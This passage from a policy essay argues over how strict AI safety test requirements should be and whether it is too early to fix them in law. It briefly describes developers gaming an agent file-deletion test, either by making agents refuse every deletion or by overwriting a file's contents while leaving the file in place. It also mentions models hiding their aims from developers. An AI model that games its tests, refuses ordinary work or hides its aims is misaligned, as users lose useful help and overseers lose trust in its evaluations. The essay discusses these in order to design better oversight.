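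| Breach | None stated | The regulator can stop sales, and fines for concealment rise with revenue. Passing is not a defence in court. |
| Rivals | Developers may adjust their safeguards if comparable systems have weaker ones. | No relaxation until the regulator has tried to bring all developers to the same level |

A developer with 100 clean runs and a lenient tester could truthfully claim to meet the weak version. The strong version is longer and would be hard for a small firm to meet. If each run cost $30 in computing and checking, the shorter test would cost about $90,000. That is trivial for a leading company but perhaps a year's profit for a firm of five, which is an argument for using the levy to pay for small firms' tests.

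### The objection that it is too early

Many researchers doubt that anyone knows enough to write the strong version for the most serious risks. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found no clear methods for defining acceptable risk or for linking it to what a model can do. There is also no consensus on how to keep capability tests valid as models change, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that tests of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple choices in experimental design.

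Laws and proposals are advancing faster than the science they depend on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and finds that the most important requirements, including outside audits and evaluations of severe risks, depend on methods that don't exist yet. Early wording also spreads. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* observes that companies' frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, so a poor measure in one company's policy can end up in several statutes.

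A bad measure does harm once firms have to meet it. Developers could pass the deletion test by training agents to refuse any request to delete a file, which would make them useless for tidying a disk. If the test checked only that a file still existed, developers could also train agents to overwrite its contents. Brundage and colleagues expect this kind of gaming. They also worry that traditional standards change over years while AI systems change within months. They propose general, durable goals and flexible practices.

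That is only half right. General goals with flexible practices are how the AI Act came to require an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which a company can interpret very loosely. The objection is strong against fixing a test method for ten years, but much weaker against duties that don't depend on the method, such as publishing every attempt, accepting an assigned tester and giving reasons for a change. Those duties would have made sense in 1967 and still do. A numerical target falls in between, and is safe to fix early where people can easily recognise a failure, as they can with a deleted database.

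IPsec shows the risk of naming a technology too soon, since TLS later did much of the job better. The deletion clause doesn't name a technique for keeping agents under control, so a better technique could replace today's without a revision.

Waiting also has a drawback, because firms accept requirements more readily before they have much to lose. Anthropic promised a pause in 2023, when one seemed remote, and withdrew the promise once it had more to lose. A legal duty adopted then would have been harder to withdraw, though it might also have locked in a scale of safety levels that Anthropic later found unworkable.

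No good test exists for some dangers, such as a model hiding its aims from its developers, so a numerical requirement for them would give false assurance. The committee could instead require developers to give their evidence to assigned reviewers, who would publish their doubts. It could also set a date by which it must decide whether any test is good enough to become mandatory.
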